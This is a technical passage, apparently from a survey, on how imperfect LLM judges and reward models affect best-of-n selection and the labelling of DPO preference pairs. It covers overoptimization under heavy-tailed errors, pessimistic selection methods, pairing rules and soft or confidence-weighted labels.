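The weight n·uⁿ⁻¹ concentrates near u = 1 as n grows. The selected answer comes from the top 1% of scores about 4% of the time with 4 answers and about 47% of the time with 64. A fault that affects only the very highest scores therefore rarely affects the selection in small pools but often does in large ones.

For example, suppose true quality rises steadily with the judge's score, so that Q(u) = u, except in the judge's top 1%, where true quality is only 0.2. This judge still orders about 98% of pairs correctly.

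| Answers in the pool | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality of the pick | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.26 |

The best pool size is about 11 answers. As the pool grows beyond that, the judge's scores for the answers it picks keep rising, but their true quality falls. Gao and colleagues charted this pattern, called overoptimization, in 2023.

Gui and colleagues prove that the selected answer's quality can fall as n grows only if Q decreases somewhere. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, the selected answer's quality does the same as n grows. A developer can then increase n until an extra answer no longer helps and stop there, without risk of missing a higher peak at some larger n.

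### Thin and heavy tails

Whether Q starts to fall depends largely on how often the judge makes very large errors. Suppose half of the policy's answers are right, with quality 1, and half are wrong, with quality 0. The judge's score is the quality plus a random error. The table shows the probability that an answer is right given its score, for three error distributions with standard scale.

| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Student t errors (3 degrees of freedom) |
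|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 98.9% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 73% | 51% |

If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer 0, a score of 10 means the judge's error was 9 on a right answer or 10 on a wrong one. Normal errors have thin tails, so an error of 10 is thousands of times rarer than an error of 9, and the answer is almost certainly right. With Laplace errors, each extra unit of error is rarer by the same factor, so a score of 10 is no stronger evidence that the answer is right than a score of 1. Student t errors have heavy tails, so an error of 100 is almost as common as an error of 99, and a score of 100 gives almost no information about whether the answer is right.

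As the pool grows, the winning score rises and the pick moves down the table. Gui and colleagues prove the general result for cases where true quality has an upper limit and the errors don't depend on quality. With normal errors, the quality of the pick approaches the best the policy can produce. With Laplace errors it levels off below that, and with heavy-tailed errors it falls back to the average quality of a randomly chosen answer.

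Other analyses reach similar conclusions. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) considers answers whose score exceeds a threshold, assuming true quality has no upper limit. If the errors have tails thinner than any exponential, the average true quality of these answers grows without limit as the threshold rises. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that as one maximizes a measure, its correlation with the goal weakens only slowly if the errors are normally distributed, but can become negative if they follow a power law.

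A strong correlation with true quality doesn't change which of these cases applies. In simulations with up to 512 answers, Gui and colleagues found that a higher correlation made the decline under heavy-tailed errors start later and made it smaller, but didn't prevent it. The decline can also start beyond the largest n tested. Student t errors with 30 degrees of freedom eventually cancel all the gains, but quality was still rising at 512 answers. Similarly, a curve that rises up to n = 64 doesn't show what will happen at n = 1,000.

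Even normally distributed errors can make best-of-n worse if they are larger for bad answers than for good ones. The highest scores then come mostly from bad answers, because their scores vary the most. In simulations with such errors, best-of-n did worse than random choice in the case with the largest decline. Good rank accuracy did not prevent a decline, since it reached 0.828 in one of the failing cases.

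The evidence from real judges is mixed. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of tasks and reward models, with 32 answers per prompt. Declines at the top were rare and all occurred in code generation, though pools of 32 are too small to show what happens with hundreds of answers. They also used four reward models to score 256 answers per problem on two mathematics benchmarks. When the models saw both the question and the answer, any decline was small enough that it could have been due to chance. When one model saw only the answer, its best pool size dropped from 64 to 4, and its share of correct picks fell by 6 percentage points as the pool grew from 4 to 256 answers.

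By contrast, *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) found clear declines on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with an older reward model called OASST. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) found the same with OASST and with two newer but small reward models. The policies and reward models differ between these studies, so the results don't contradict each other, but they do mean that a developer can't infer a safe pool size from results with another judge.

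### A limit on how far selection can go

Best-of-n limits the harm from overrated answers because it can only choose answers that the policy samples. It is therefore at most n times as likely to return any given answer as a single sample from the policy would be. If the policy gives an overrated answer once in a million tries, that answer has at most a 0.01% chance of appearing in a pool of 100.

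The same limit holds for the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The quantile u is uniform for the policy's own answers and has density n·uⁿ⁻¹ for the picks. The divergence is therefore

∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n + (n − 1) · E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n,

because the average of log u under this density is −1/n. If some answers can tie, the formula is an upper bound. It gives 0.64 for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.24 for n = 512. Once n is large, doubling the pool adds only about 0.69.

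*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) uses this slow growth to bound how far selection can move the reward. For rewards whose tails shrink at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), the bound grows like (log n)^(1/θ). The paper concludes that best-of-n avoids the severe failures that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can suffer under such rewards. Best-of-n can still do damage, however. In the example with the faulty top 1%, picking from a pool of 256 gives a KL divergence of only 4.5, yet the picks are worse than random ones.

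### Capping the pool and penalizing unfamiliar answers

The simplest remedy is to use a smaller n. Gui and colleagues use labelled answers to check whether the judge's top-scored candidates are worse than the average answer to the same prompt, and cap n if they are. They choose the cap using half of the data and test it on the other half. The check reliably predicted where a cap would help, about as well as ordinary rank accuracy did. It requires correctness labels and can't detect faults that appear only in pools larger than the ones tested.

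Yu and colleagues instead lower the scores of answers that look unfamiliar. Their reasoning is that a reward model is accurate on typical answers and unreliable on unusual ones, which large pools are more likely to contain. They train a small network on typical answers from the policy to predict the reward model's internal features. On similar answers the network predicts well, and on unusual ones it makes larger errors. The system then picks the answer with the highest

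score − λ · (prediction error),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is a pessimistic score, because it assumes the worst about answers the judge may not understand. Unlike recalibration, it can change the pick, since two answers with the same score can have different penalties.

Yu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the policy and OASST as the reward model, with pools of up to 512 answers. They trained the small network only on answers to GSM8K problems, but also tested it on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and on a varied set of reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any pool size, followed by the accuracy at 512 answers.

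| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model score | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Score minus penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K and also raised the peak. On the two harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked best. This is good evidence for the penalty, but it also shows how bad the reward model was on those benchmarks. When using a judge's scores makes selection worse than ignoring them, subtracting a penalty fixes only part of the problem.

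It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from better reasoning. In one example that Yu and colleagues analyze, the answer that the reward model scored highest among 1,000 was long, wrong and in the wrong format. The penalty moved it down to 996th place, a drop they attribute to its format. An unusual format is easy to detect, but a fluent answer with a subtle mistake may not look unusual at all. The penalty could also lower the score of an original solution.

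### Coverage and regularized selection

Huang and colleagues ask how well any selection method could do with an imperfect judge. They measure the judge by ε², its average squared error on answers from the policy. The other quantity in their analysis is *coverage*, which describes how likely the policy is to produce the good answers one hopes to find. For a target policy π* and the starting policy π_ref, it is

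C = average of π*(answer) / π_ref(answer), over answers from π*.

If the target always gives one particular answer and the starting policy gives it 1% of the time, then C = 100. A high C means poor coverage.

Every selection method provably falls short of the target by at least ¼ · √(C · ε²) in some cases, because the judge's average squared error, ε², can be small even when the judge is badly wrong about a rare answer. If the judge is wrong by 0.2 about an answer with a probability of 1% and right about everything else, its average squared error is only 0.01 × 0.2² = 0.0004, equivalent to a typical error of 0.02. With C = 100, the shortfall is at least 0.05, and no amount of sampling can remove it.

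Squared error penalizes a judge even for errors that don't change which answer best-of-n selects. A judge that scores every answer exactly 0.5 too high has a large squared error but still picks the best answer. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may be conservative for this reason.

For best-of-n itself, they prove that a well-chosen n can achieve the best possible guarantee, but only under a strict form of coverage that limits the ratio π*/π_ref for every answer and not just on average. Past a critical pool size, performance gets worse. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, doesn't always take the top answer. It maximizes the average score minus a penalty on the χ² divergence, another measure of distance from the starting policy, which punishes large increases in an answer's probability more severely than KL does. The solution to this problem gives each answer the probability

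π_ref(answer) · max(0, (score − λ) / β),

where β is the strength of the penalty and λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The system approximates this distribution by sampling answers and accepting or rejecting them at random, with better odds for higher scores.

Suppose one in 1,000 of a policy's answers is worthless but scores 1, and the rest have a true quality of 0.5 and a score of 0.5. Best-of-n with 5,000 samples returns a worthless answer 99% of the time. Regularized selection with β = 0.1 returns one 0.6% of the time, however large n is. Huang and colleagues prove that their method's guarantee doesn't deteriorate as n grows, and in their GSM8K experiments its accuracy held up in large pools where best-of-n's accuracy declined.

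Because of this protection, regularized selection would return the rare answer in this example only 0.6% of the time even if that answer were truly excellent. Yu and colleagues criticize the method as too conservative and note that it struggles to beat best-of-n with a well-tuned pool size. Huang and colleagues report several cases in which it beat best-of-n, but with an untuned number of samples.

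Both kinds of pessimism also require more of the judge than plain best-of-n does, because they depend on the scale of its scores as well as their order. Multiplying every score by 10 never changes a best-of-n pick, but in regularized selection it has the same effect as dividing β by 10, and in the method of Yu and colleagues it makes the penalty ten times weaker relative to the score. Yu and colleagues normalize the score and the penalty to the same spread before combining them. If a judge ranks well but gives closely spaced scores on some prompts, best-of-n is unaffected, but the same λ or β would be far too strong on those prompts.

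## Labelling preference pairs for DPO: the right sign on the chosen pairs

A developer who uses a judge to build a DPO training set has to decide which of the sampled answers to each prompt to pair.

The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical recipe used for a family of Japanese language models. The developers sampled four answers per prompt from the policy, and a judge rated each from 1 to 10. The highest-rated and lowest-rated answers formed the pair, with ties broken at random. The developers then dropped any pair in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, because the policy might otherwise have learned about length instead of quality.

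Labelling takes more work if the judge compares answers instead of rating them. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) sampled five answers per prompt and had the judge compare all ten pairs to find the best and worst. With 60,000 prompts, that took 600,000 comparisons.

### What a hard label passes on

Let w be the chosen answer and l the rejected one. DPO compares how far the policy π has moved from its starting point π_ref on each answer. The difference is the policy's *margin*:

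m = β log[π(w) / π_ref(w)] − β log[π(l) / π_ref(l)].

The loss on the pair is −log σ(m). This is the loss for training a reward model, with the policy's own log-probabilities in place of scores. Each training step moves the policy's weights in the direction

β · σ(−m) · [∇ log π(w) − ∇ log π(l)].

The bracketed term makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, and σ(−m) scales the update. The judge's scores determine only which answer is w and which is l, so a hard label keeps only the sign of the difference between them. At the start of training m is 0, so every pair has a weight of 0.5, whether the judge scored the two answers 9 and 2 or 7.01 and 7.00.

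Low reward variance therefore does no harm here unless it comes with noise or ties. Ties matter less if the developer pairs the best answer with the worst, because a prompt is then useless only when all its answers tie.

A wrong label swaps the chosen response w and the rejected response l, which reverses the update. If a fraction a of the labels is correct and the errors are random, the average update at the start of training is 2a − 1 times what perfect labels would give. This factor is about a third at 67% accuracy and 0.58 at 79%.

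Wrong labels also gain weight as training goes on. Suppose the policy has learned from other pairs to favour the better answer in some pair by a margin of 2. That pair's weight is σ(−2) = 0.12 if its label is right, but if the label is wrong, m is −2 and the weight is 0.88, about seven times as large.

Random labelling errors at least partly cancel across pairs, but systematic errors add up. If a judge errs mainly by favouring longer answers, for example, the policy learns to write longer answers.

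### Accuracy on the selected pairs

What matters is the judge's accuracy on the pairs that end up in the training set, and the developer's pairing rule affects this a great deal. In the normal model used earlier for best-of-n, scores have a within-prompt correlation of ρ with true quality. If two scores differ by g standard deviations, the judge has the pair in the right order with probability

Φ(ρg / √(2(1 − ρ²))),

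where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With ρ = 0.5, that is 54% for a gap of 0.25 and 79% for a gap of 2. The table averages over all the pairs that each rule would select, for the same judge throughout. Quality is in standard deviations from the prompt's average.

| Pair | Labels right | Quality of chosen answer | Quality of rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random answers | 67% | +0.28 | −0.28 |
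| Best and second of 4 | 61% | +0.51 | +0.15 |
| Best and third of 4 | 70% | +0.51 | −0.15 |
| Best and worst of 4 | 79% | +0.51 | −0.51 |
| Best and a random other of 16 | 76% | +0.88 | −0.06 |
| Best and worst of 16 | 92% | +0.88 | −0.88 |

A judge that looks mediocre on random pairs can supply fairly clean labels if the developer pairs only the highest- and lowest-scored answers. A benchmark of random pairs would understate the judge's accuracy on these pairs, and a benchmark of near-equal answers would understate it even more. The best test compares the judge's labels with human labels on pairs made with the developer's own policy, pool size and pairing rule.

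A judge can label a pair correctly without finding the best answer. The earlier prompt had answers of quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. The judge that swaps the top two would choose the 0.70 answer and reject the 0.68 one. The judge that swaps the bottom two would choose 0.90 and reject 0.69. Both labels are right, but the model would learn little from the first pair, whose answers differ in quality by only 0.02.

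Shi and colleagues tested whether a more accurate judge leads to a better policy. They first fine-tuned two small models on answers written by DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model. Each model then judged pairs of its own answers, either unaided or with DeepSeek's answer as a reference, and trained on the resulting labels. In separate tests on human-labelled pairs, references from GPT-4o had raised the judging accuracy of the original Llama-3-8B from 72.3% to 77.5%.

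| Labels for DPO | Llama: AlpacaEval | Llama: Arena-Hard | Qwen: AlpacaEval | Qwen: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Word overlap with the reference | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| Self-judging, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Self-judging with reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |

The reference-guided labels gave better policies in all four comparisons. More accurate labels could explain this, but Shi and colleagues did not measure accuracy on the training pairs. Both benchmarks also use a language model as the judge, which may share some of the labelling judge's preferences.

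### Wide gaps and close pairs

Even if wider gaps give cleaner labels, selecting for them also exaggerates the effect of everything that influences the score, including the judge's biases. Suppose the score has a correlation of 0.3 with length, and length is unrelated to quality. In the normal model, the chosen answer is the longer one in 60% of random pairs but in 67% of best-against-worst pairs from pools of four. The length limit in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* addresses the length bias, but it can't remove a bias towards headings or a confident tone.

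A very bad rejected answer may also carry little information. If a policy almost never writes gibberish, learning to avoid it won't improve the policy much. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) describes the literature as split between methods that maximize the quality gap and methods that prefer minimal differences.

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found strong evidence for training on pairs with wide rating gaps. They divided UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of prompts and rated answers, into three groups by the size of the gap, and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Performance fell steadily from the widest gaps to the narrowest. One reason could be wrong labels, which are most common in close pairs. Another could be *likelihood displacement*, in which both answers become less probable during training. DPO allows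 this because its loss depends only on how probable the chosen answer is relative to the rejected one. If the chosen answer becomes half as probable and the rejected one a tenth as probable, the loss still falls, and the lost probability goes to other answers that may be worse than either.

The close pairs were still useful. Pang and colleagues trained with DPO on the pairs with wider gaps, then had the policy simply imitate the chosen answers from the closest pairs. This gave a length-controlled win rate of 14.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 9.4% for ordinary DPO, and also did better than stopping after the wider gaps. That makes sense if the problem with close pairs is that their labels are sometimes reversed, because imitating the slightly worse of two answers does little harm, whereas lowering the probability of the better one can do damage. The method did worse than ordinary DPO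 on Arena-Hard, so the benefit isn't general.

Widening the gap between the chosen and rejected answers usually means choosing a better answer as well as rejecting a worse one. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) separated these effects in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* They used a reward model to sort five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt into quality tiers, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on different combinations of tiers. The model's length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate was 12.7% before DPO.

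| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Second best | 33.6% |
| Second best | Worst | 30.9% |
| Second worst | Worst | 25.8% |

Improving the chosen answer from second worst to best added 10.7 points, while making the rejected answer as bad as possible, instead of nearly as good as the chosen one, added only 2.9. A stricter test kept the chosen answers identical and widened the average reward gap between chosen and rejected answers. Widening it from 1.92 to 3.54 added 1.4 percentage points, and widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 on a weaker set of chosen answers added 0.8. Better chosen answers added 7 to 9 points when the gap stayed about the same.

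A formula helps to explain this. If the chosen and rejected answers come independently from distributions π_w and π_l, Pan and colleagues prove that the policy with the lowest DPO loss gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref · (π_w / π_l)^(1/β).

When β = 1 and the rejected answers come from the starting policy, π_l equals π_ref and the result is π_w, so the policy ends up imitating the chosen answers. In an experiment close to this case, DPO with fixed chosen answers and fresh rejected ones reached a win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for plain imitation of the chosen answers.

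Other experiments mostly agree. *AIR* (2025) favours moderate score gaps and finds that a pair rated 9 and 7 is more useful for training than a pair rated 3 and 1. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) sampled 200 answers per prompt and got the best results when the chosen answer scored as high as possible and the rejected one scored two standard deviations below the mean, rather than at the very bottom. This beat the conventional pairing by about 3 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The policy still learned little when the two scores were close.

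The chosen answer may not dominate as strongly when the policy writes both answers itself. Pan and colleagues drew many answers from other models, so the policy could learn something new from the best ones. A policy could already produce its own best-of-four answer, so it learns less from imitating it. In practice, though, the judge has a similar task in both cases. It must rank a truly good answer first, as in best-of-n, and reliably rank the rejected answer below it. It need not order the answers in between or find the very worst.

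### Preference Proxy Evaluations: which measure predicted the votes

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports an unusually direct test of what makes a judge good for training. The UC Berkeley group trained the same model with nine different reward models and let people vote on the results. Although the title refers to RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the group trained with DPO, so the study is evidence about labelling pairs and not about online reinforcement learning.

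The starting policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, the chosen answer was the one it scored highest, and the rejected answer came from a random position in its ranking, the same position for every reward model. Chatbot Arena users then compared the nine trained policies and three untrained models, casting 12,190 blind votes over six days in September 2024.

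The policy trained with Athene-RM-70B scored 1216, and the starting policy scored 1178. On the Arena scale, a 38-point lead corresponds to winning about 55% of votes. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the starting policy, at 1172 to 1176, but they may have been no worse, since the scores are uncertain by about 10 points either way. One of those four was trained with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, by far the largest reward model in the study.

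Frick and colleagues then checked which offline measures would have predicted these results. Pairwise accuracy on human preferences predicted them best, and their evaluations reached a correlation of 0.77 with the Arena outcomes. A reward model's performance on its weakest categories of prompt was more predictive than its average performance. How well it ranked 20 chatbots overall barely predicted the results, and scores on the original RewardBench were negatively correlated with the votes.

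The DPO gradient would suggest this pattern. A reward model can rank chatbots well despite errors on single pairs, because those errors cancel when averaged over thousands of prompts, but DPO trains on the single pairs. *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a web summary of the project published by Frick, Li and colleagues, includes an example in its scores for hard prompts. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked the chatbots almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but got only 57% of pairs right, and its policy scored 1173. InternLM2-7B-Reward had a rank correlation of 0.76 but got 62% of pairs right, and its policy scored 1204.

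The evidence is thin, however. With only nine policies, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95, and choosing the best of many measures after seeing the results inflates the correlation. The study also used only one starting policy. Frick and colleagues warn that an online algorithm such as PPO may need a reward model with different properties.

Later work has not settled how far the finding holds. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, also compared an offline benchmark with trained policies, but they trained the policies with PPO. Their benchmark tests whether a simple classifier can read six qualities, such as correctness and harmlessness, from a reward model's internal representations, rather than measuring pairwise accuracy. They report that benchmark scores correlate strongly with the quality of the trained policies,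 which supports their benchmark for PPO but doesn't replicate the DPO result.

### The same judge with better labels

Differences in results between judges have many possible explanations, because judges differ in more than accuracy. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, came closer to changing only the signs. They labelled the same pairs with a judge's stated verdicts, with human ("gold") labels, and with a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the human preference from the judge's internal activations without changing the judge. They then trained small policies with DPO on each set of labels and measured the policies' accuracy on held-out pairs with human labels, where chance is 50%.

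The pairs came from RewardBench 2 and the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the worse answer looks better on the surface.

| Pairs and judge | Policy size | Verdict labels | Probe labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, Qwen 7B | 1.5B | 46.3% | 78.7% | 82.5% |
| LLMBar, Qwen 7B | 3B | 62.5% | 77.5% | 86.3% |
| RewardBench 2, Qwen 7B | 1.5B | 90.6% | 93.1% | 96.0% |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma 9B | 1.5B | 94.0% | 95.1% | 96.3% |
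| RewardBench 2, Qwen 7B | 3B | 92.3% | 93.4% | 96.3% |

On LLMBar, only about 53% of the verdict labels were right, and the smaller policy learned nothing useful from them. Probe labels closed about 90% of the gap between verdict labels and human labels. On RewardBench 2, the verdict labels already worked well, and the gains from probe labels were small. A repeat of the last row found no difference, so Mukherjee and Sitaram count it as a draw. In that setting, the gain was 2.9 points with 256 or 512 pairs but only 1.1 with all 1,387.

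There are reasons to be cautious about the large gains on LLMBar. The test set for the smaller policy had only 80 pairs, so 46.3% is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Longer answers are usually worse on this benchmark, so preferring the shorter one is right 80% of the time, and the probe may have learned that rule from its human labels. When Mukherjee and Sitaram removed length and other surface features, probe accuracy across 50 judges fell from 84.6% to 68.6%, still well above chance, but they trained no policies on those stricter labels. The experiment also measures how well a policy tells good answers from bad ones, which may differ from how well it writes.

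### After the labelling ends

Once DPO training begins, the judge isn't used again. Suppose it slightly favours longer answers, and the longest answer in the training set has 800 words. The policy learns that longer is better and may start to write answers of 1,500 words. The judge might score these badly, but it isn't run on them, and the loss depends only on the probabilities of answers in the dataset.

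The gradient shows the same limit for good answers. In a tabular policy, a DPO step changes only the logits of the two answers in the pair. Pan and colleagues conclude that an excellent answer missing from every pair gets no training signal. In a real language model, shared parameters can still make such an answer more or less probable, but the judge does not determine which.

Fixed labels also limit the harm a flaw in the judge can do. With pools of four, the overrated closing phrase from the earlier example appears in about 4% of the chosen answers, and that share stays the same even if the policy starts using the phrase more often.

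A developer can sample new answers from the trained policy, have the judge label them and run DPO again. In the example above, the new pairs would include some 1,500-word answers, which the judge could mark as rejected. But if the judge marks them as chosen, another round makes the problem worse. The more often the developer repeats the cycle, the more the process resembles online reinforcement learning.

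## Judge confidence as soft preference labels

A hard label is the same for a 55% preference and a 99% preference. If the judge also supplies a probability p that the chosen answer is better, the developer can train on p instead of the hard label. Whether this helps depends on where p comes from and how the loss uses it.

### Getting a probability from a judge

An LLM judge computes probabilities for verdicts just as it does for ratings. If the verdict tokens A and B have logits (unnormalized scores) a and b, the probability of A is exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)). This takes one call but requires access to the logits. Without that access, the developer can run the judge several times at a nonzero temperature and use the share of verdicts for A. With ten runs, this estimate has a standard error of about 0.14 if the long-run share is 0.7. The developer can also ask the judge to state its confidence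 as a percentage.

If the judge scores answers one at a time, p is usually σ(r₁ − r₂). Training on preference data sets the scale of a reward model's scores, but nothing comparable sets the scale of an LLM judge's 1-to-10 ratings, so a one-point lead need not mean a 73% probability of being preferred.

To correct for position bias, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, ask for a verdict in both orders and average the two probabilities that A is better:

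p̄ = (p when A comes first + p when A comes second) / 2.

If position adds 0.1 to the judge's probability in one order and subtracts 0.1 in the other, averaging the two probabilities removes the bias exactly. If position instead shifts the log-odds, the average still favours the right answer but understates the preference. For example, if an unbiased judge would give 0.9 and position shifts the log-odds by 2 in either direction, the two orders give 0.985 and 0.549, which average to 0.77. Averaging the log-odds and converting back to a probability would recover 0.9.

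A judge's probabilities should be averaged over both answer orders before a verdict is chosen. Wang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B choose between A, B and a tie in both orders. Combining the two verdicts gave 56.7% accuracy on RewardBench, while averaging the probabilities first gave 73.1%. When the two verdicts disagree, the relative strength of the two preferences still helps to identify the better answer.

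Averaging a judge's preferences over both orders of the texts also exposes some false confidence. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) tested judges on which of two texts was more relevant to a search query. Between about 24% and 45% of verdicts flipped when the order changed, depending on the model. In around three quarters of those cases, the judge's confidence was above 0.95 in both orders. Either order alone would have produced a very strong label, but averaging the two gives a label close to 0.5.

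### The margin that a soft label sets

In the soft-label version of DPO, often called conservative DPO, the loss on a pair is

−p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m),

where m is the policy's margin, the scaled log-ratio from the previous section. The strength of the update is p − σ(m), so it reaches zero when σ(m) = p, which means

m = log(p / (1 − p)).

| p | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
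| Best margin | 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 2.20 | 4.60 | no limit |

A hard label sets p = 1, so a larger margin always lowers the loss. With a soft label, the loss starts to rise once the margin grows too large, and the update then reduces the margin.

Hard labels from many people can have the same effect as a soft label. If 70 of 100 people prefer A and each vote enters the dataset as a separate hard label, the average loss equals the loss for a soft label of p = 0.7. Using only the majority verdict would change the label to p = 1.

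If p comes from a Bradley-Terry reward model, log(p / (1 − p)) is the score difference r₁ − r₂. Soft-label DPO then trains the policy toward the same relative probabilities as reinforcement learning with the same scores and β.

### The cost of overconfidence

Suppose 70% of people prefer A, but the judge gives p = 0.9. The loss is then smallest at a margin of 2.20 instead of 0.85. With β = 1, training should multiply the probability ratio of A to B by 2.3, but the judge's label pushes it to multiply the ratio by 9. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the factors are about 4,800 and 3.5 billion. Even the larger change may be modest per token in a long answer, but it is far more than the evidence supports.

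One can measure the harm by scoring the policy against the true preference of 70%. The expected loss is 0.61 at a margin of 0.85 and 0.76 at a margin of 2.20, compared with 0.69 for an untrained policy, whose margin is 0. Fitting the overconfident label therefore makes the policy worse at predicting people's preferences than it was before training. Underconfidence does less harm here, since a label of 0.55 leads to a loss of 0.66, which is still lower than the untrained policy's.

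A policy that predicts preferences more accurately can still give worse answers. Suppose the starting policy gives a mediocre answer 60% of the time and a better one 10% of the time, and 70% of people prefer the better one. With β = 1, training on the correct label raises the ratio of better to mediocre answers from 0.17 to 0.39, so a system that always returns the policy's most probable answer still returns the mediocre one. Training on the overconfident label raises the ratio to 1.5, so the system returns the better answer. A smaller β could achieve the same result with the correct label.

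*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) found this kind of mismatch in its experiments. Soft-label DPO was the most accurate method on average at classifying preferences, but it often produced worse text than ordinary DPO. On a dataset of everyday plans, soft-label DPO's answers beat those of a larger model, PaLM 2-L, 76.0% of the time, while ordinary DPO's answers beat them 83.2% of the time.

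### Confidence as a weight

The same paper proposes a different use of p, *geometric averaging*, which multiplies the margin by 2p − 1 inside the ordinary DPO loss:

−log σ((2p − 1) · m).

A pair with p = 0.5 has no effect, and a pair with p = 1 counts as it would in ordinary DPO. This weighting raised the win rate on the planning dataset to 85.5%. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, win rates were 86.2% for ordinary DPO, 83.3% for soft labels and 88.9% for geometric averaging. PaLM 2-L both supplied the labels and judged the results, so some of the gain may reflect that model's own preferences.

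*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) puts the factor outside the loss. Its method, CW-PO (confidence-weighted preference optimization), multiplies each pair's whole loss by 2(p − 0.5), which equals 2p − 1.

At the start of training, when m = 0, all three methods give a pair the same strength, p − 0.5. They differ only as the policy learns. The table shows how the strength changes for one pair with p = 0.7. A negative number means the update shrinks the margin.

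| Loss | Strength at margin 0 | Strength at margin 2 | Best margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.50 | 0.12 | no limit |
| Soft label | 0.20 | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| CW-PO | 0.20 | 0.05 | no limit |
| Geometric averaging | 0.20 | 0.12 | no limit |

In CW-PO and geometric averaging, p controls how much a pair counts relative to other pairs but doesn't determine where the policy stops. An overconfident label of 0.9 instead of 0.7 doubles the pair's initial strength, from 0.20 to 0.40. If every p is close to 1, both methods reduce to ordinary DPO.

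### Planning for a wrong probability

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, keep the soft-label loss but assume that the judge's probability may be off. Their method, DPO-PRO, allows the true probability to lie anywhere in the range

p ± √(ρ · p(1 − p)),

where the developer chooses ρ. At each step it trains on whichever end of the range gives the current policy the higher loss. If the policy already favours the chosen answer, that is the lower end.

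With ρ = 0.1, a label of 0.9 becomes 0.81, and the best margin falls from 2.20 to 1.42. If the true probability is 0.7, this moves the margin about halfway to the right value. A label of 0.7 becomes 0.56. For labels between about 0.35 and 0.65, the range includes 0.5, so the best margin is 0 and the policy learns no preference from the pair.

The results are mixed. Kim and colleagues trained a small model, Phi-3-mini, on UltraFeedback with artificially corrupted probabilities. Without corruption, ordinary DPO had a win rate of 43.8%, compared with 40.3% to 43.2% for the three versions of DPO-PRO. Ordinary DPO also led at a flip rate of 30%. DPO-PRO led only at a flip rate of 60%, with 28.0% to 29.0% against 27.0%. Most labels favor the wrong response at that rate, so a method that learns less from its labels has a built-in advantage.

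The method did better on the task it was designed for, writing rules that decide which mothers in a health programme should receive a phone call. A judge compared each pair of rules ten times to supply p. Measured against human-written rules, every version of DPO-PRO beat ordinary DPO, with and without added noise.

A developer can also look for wrong labels without using the judge's confidence. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses the policy's own margin, standardized against recent batches. A strongly positive margin counts as evidence that the label is right, a strongly negative one suggests a reversed label, and one near the average suggests a near-tie. The loss mixes ordinary DPO, DPO with the label reversed, and a term that discourages large margins. Unlike a global noise rate, this method distinguishes reversed pairs, which still contain useful information, from near-ties, which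 contain hardly any.

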